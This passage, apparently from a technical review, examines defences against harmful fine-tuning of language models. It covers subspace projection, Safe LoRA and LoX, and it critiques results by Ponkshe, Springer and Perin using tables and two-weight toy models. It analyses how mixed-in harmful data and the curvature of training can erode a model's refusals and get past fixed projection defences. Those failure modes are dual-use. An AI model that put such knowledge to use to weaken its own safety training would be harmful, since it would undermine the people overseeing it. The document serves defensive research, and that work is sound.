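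Next, they fine-tuned the models on mathematics data with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the effect of keeping half of the update's directions. Each cell gives mathematics accuracy, then average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alignment half | Random half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 55% / 1.80 | 52% / 1.68 | 60% / 2.16 |
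| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 | 73% / 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 75% / 1.60 | 75% / 1.48 | 81% / 1.96 |

Ponkshe and colleagues find no selective effect on harm. They report that removing the alignment directions lowers mathematics accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness falls at about the same rate. In their table, however, the alignment half produced 0.12 more harm than the random half in all three models, while the gain in mathematics shrank from 3 points to none as the models got larger. This hints at selectivity but doesn't prove it, and the measurements have an unexplained oddity. In the 7B model, keeping a random 99% of the directions gave a harmfulness of 1.63, far below the 1.96 of the whole update.

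The result is still a serious problem for projection as a defence, because blocking the alignment directions also blocks useful learning, even if those directions contain somewhat more of the harm. Defences also differ in which part of an update they block. *Safe LoRA* (2024) projects later updates into the alignment subspace, while the methods above project them out of it. Knowing a direction isn't enough to decide whether to block it, because opposite steps along it can have opposite effects.

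Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for any other safety subspace by comparing the main directions of different updates. Harmful updates overlapped most with mathematics updates, not with alignment updates. They take this as evidence that no distinct safety subspace exists, but the test would miss a small one. In LoX, six directions were enough to restore refusals. If two updates each have 2,000 main directions and share six safety directions exactly, those six raise the overlap by only 0.003.

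They found similar overlaps between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. That doesn't rule out a refusal direction either, because two groups of activations can vary along exactly the same directions and still have different averages, so a single plane could separate them perfectly.

### Can training bend back into the protected directions?

The curvature argument from Springer and colleagues is a separate objection to this kind of defence. It requires three conditions, where F is again the Fisher matrix for safety, P the projection onto its d strongest directions, g the first gradient of the later training and H the matrix of that gradient's rates of change:

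1. Sensitivity is low-rank: the d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. The first step avoids the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature turns training towards them: ‖F^(1/2)·P·H·g‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose safety depends only on y, with damage ½λy², and later training minimises the loss −x − cxy. At the starting point x = y = 0, the gradient has no y component. Training then follows

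dx/dt = 1 + cy and dy/dt = cx

At first x ≈ t, so y ≈ ½ct² and the damage is about λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and about 2 at t = 2.

The first gradient has no y component, so removing that component from it would change nothing. Removing the y component at every step, or from the finished update, would keep y at zero and prevent all the damage. In this simple case, a developer can therefore stop the effect by applying a fixed projection throughout training, although Springer and colleagues describe the effect as invisible to all existing defences.

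A fixed projection can fail if the sensitive direction turns as the weights change. Suppose the safe weights form a curved valley, y = ½ρx², and the damage is ½λ(y − ½ρx²)². A projection that holds y at zero makes training leave the valley, and after training moves a distance t along x, the damage is λρ²t⁴/8. The projection has to follow the valley to prevent this, and Springer and colleagues likewise call for defences that track the sensitive subspace during training.

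The valley also shows that the three conditions don't make damage inevitable. They all hold when ρ = c, but unrestricted training then bends along with the valley and the damage grows only as t⁸. The published proof misses such cases because it subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. An appendix that lets the sensitive subspace turn also requires the pull from curvature to be stronger than the turning. Springer and colleagues didn't measure either quantity in a language model or test any defences.

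LoX strengthens safety before fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on keeping training out of any direction. Perin and colleagues mapped harmful answers over a two-dimensional slice of Llama's weights and found the aligned model close to an unsafe region. LoX moved the model to a wider safe area, where the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. If damage does grow as t⁴, however, a model that can tolerate twice as much damage stays safe only 19% longer.
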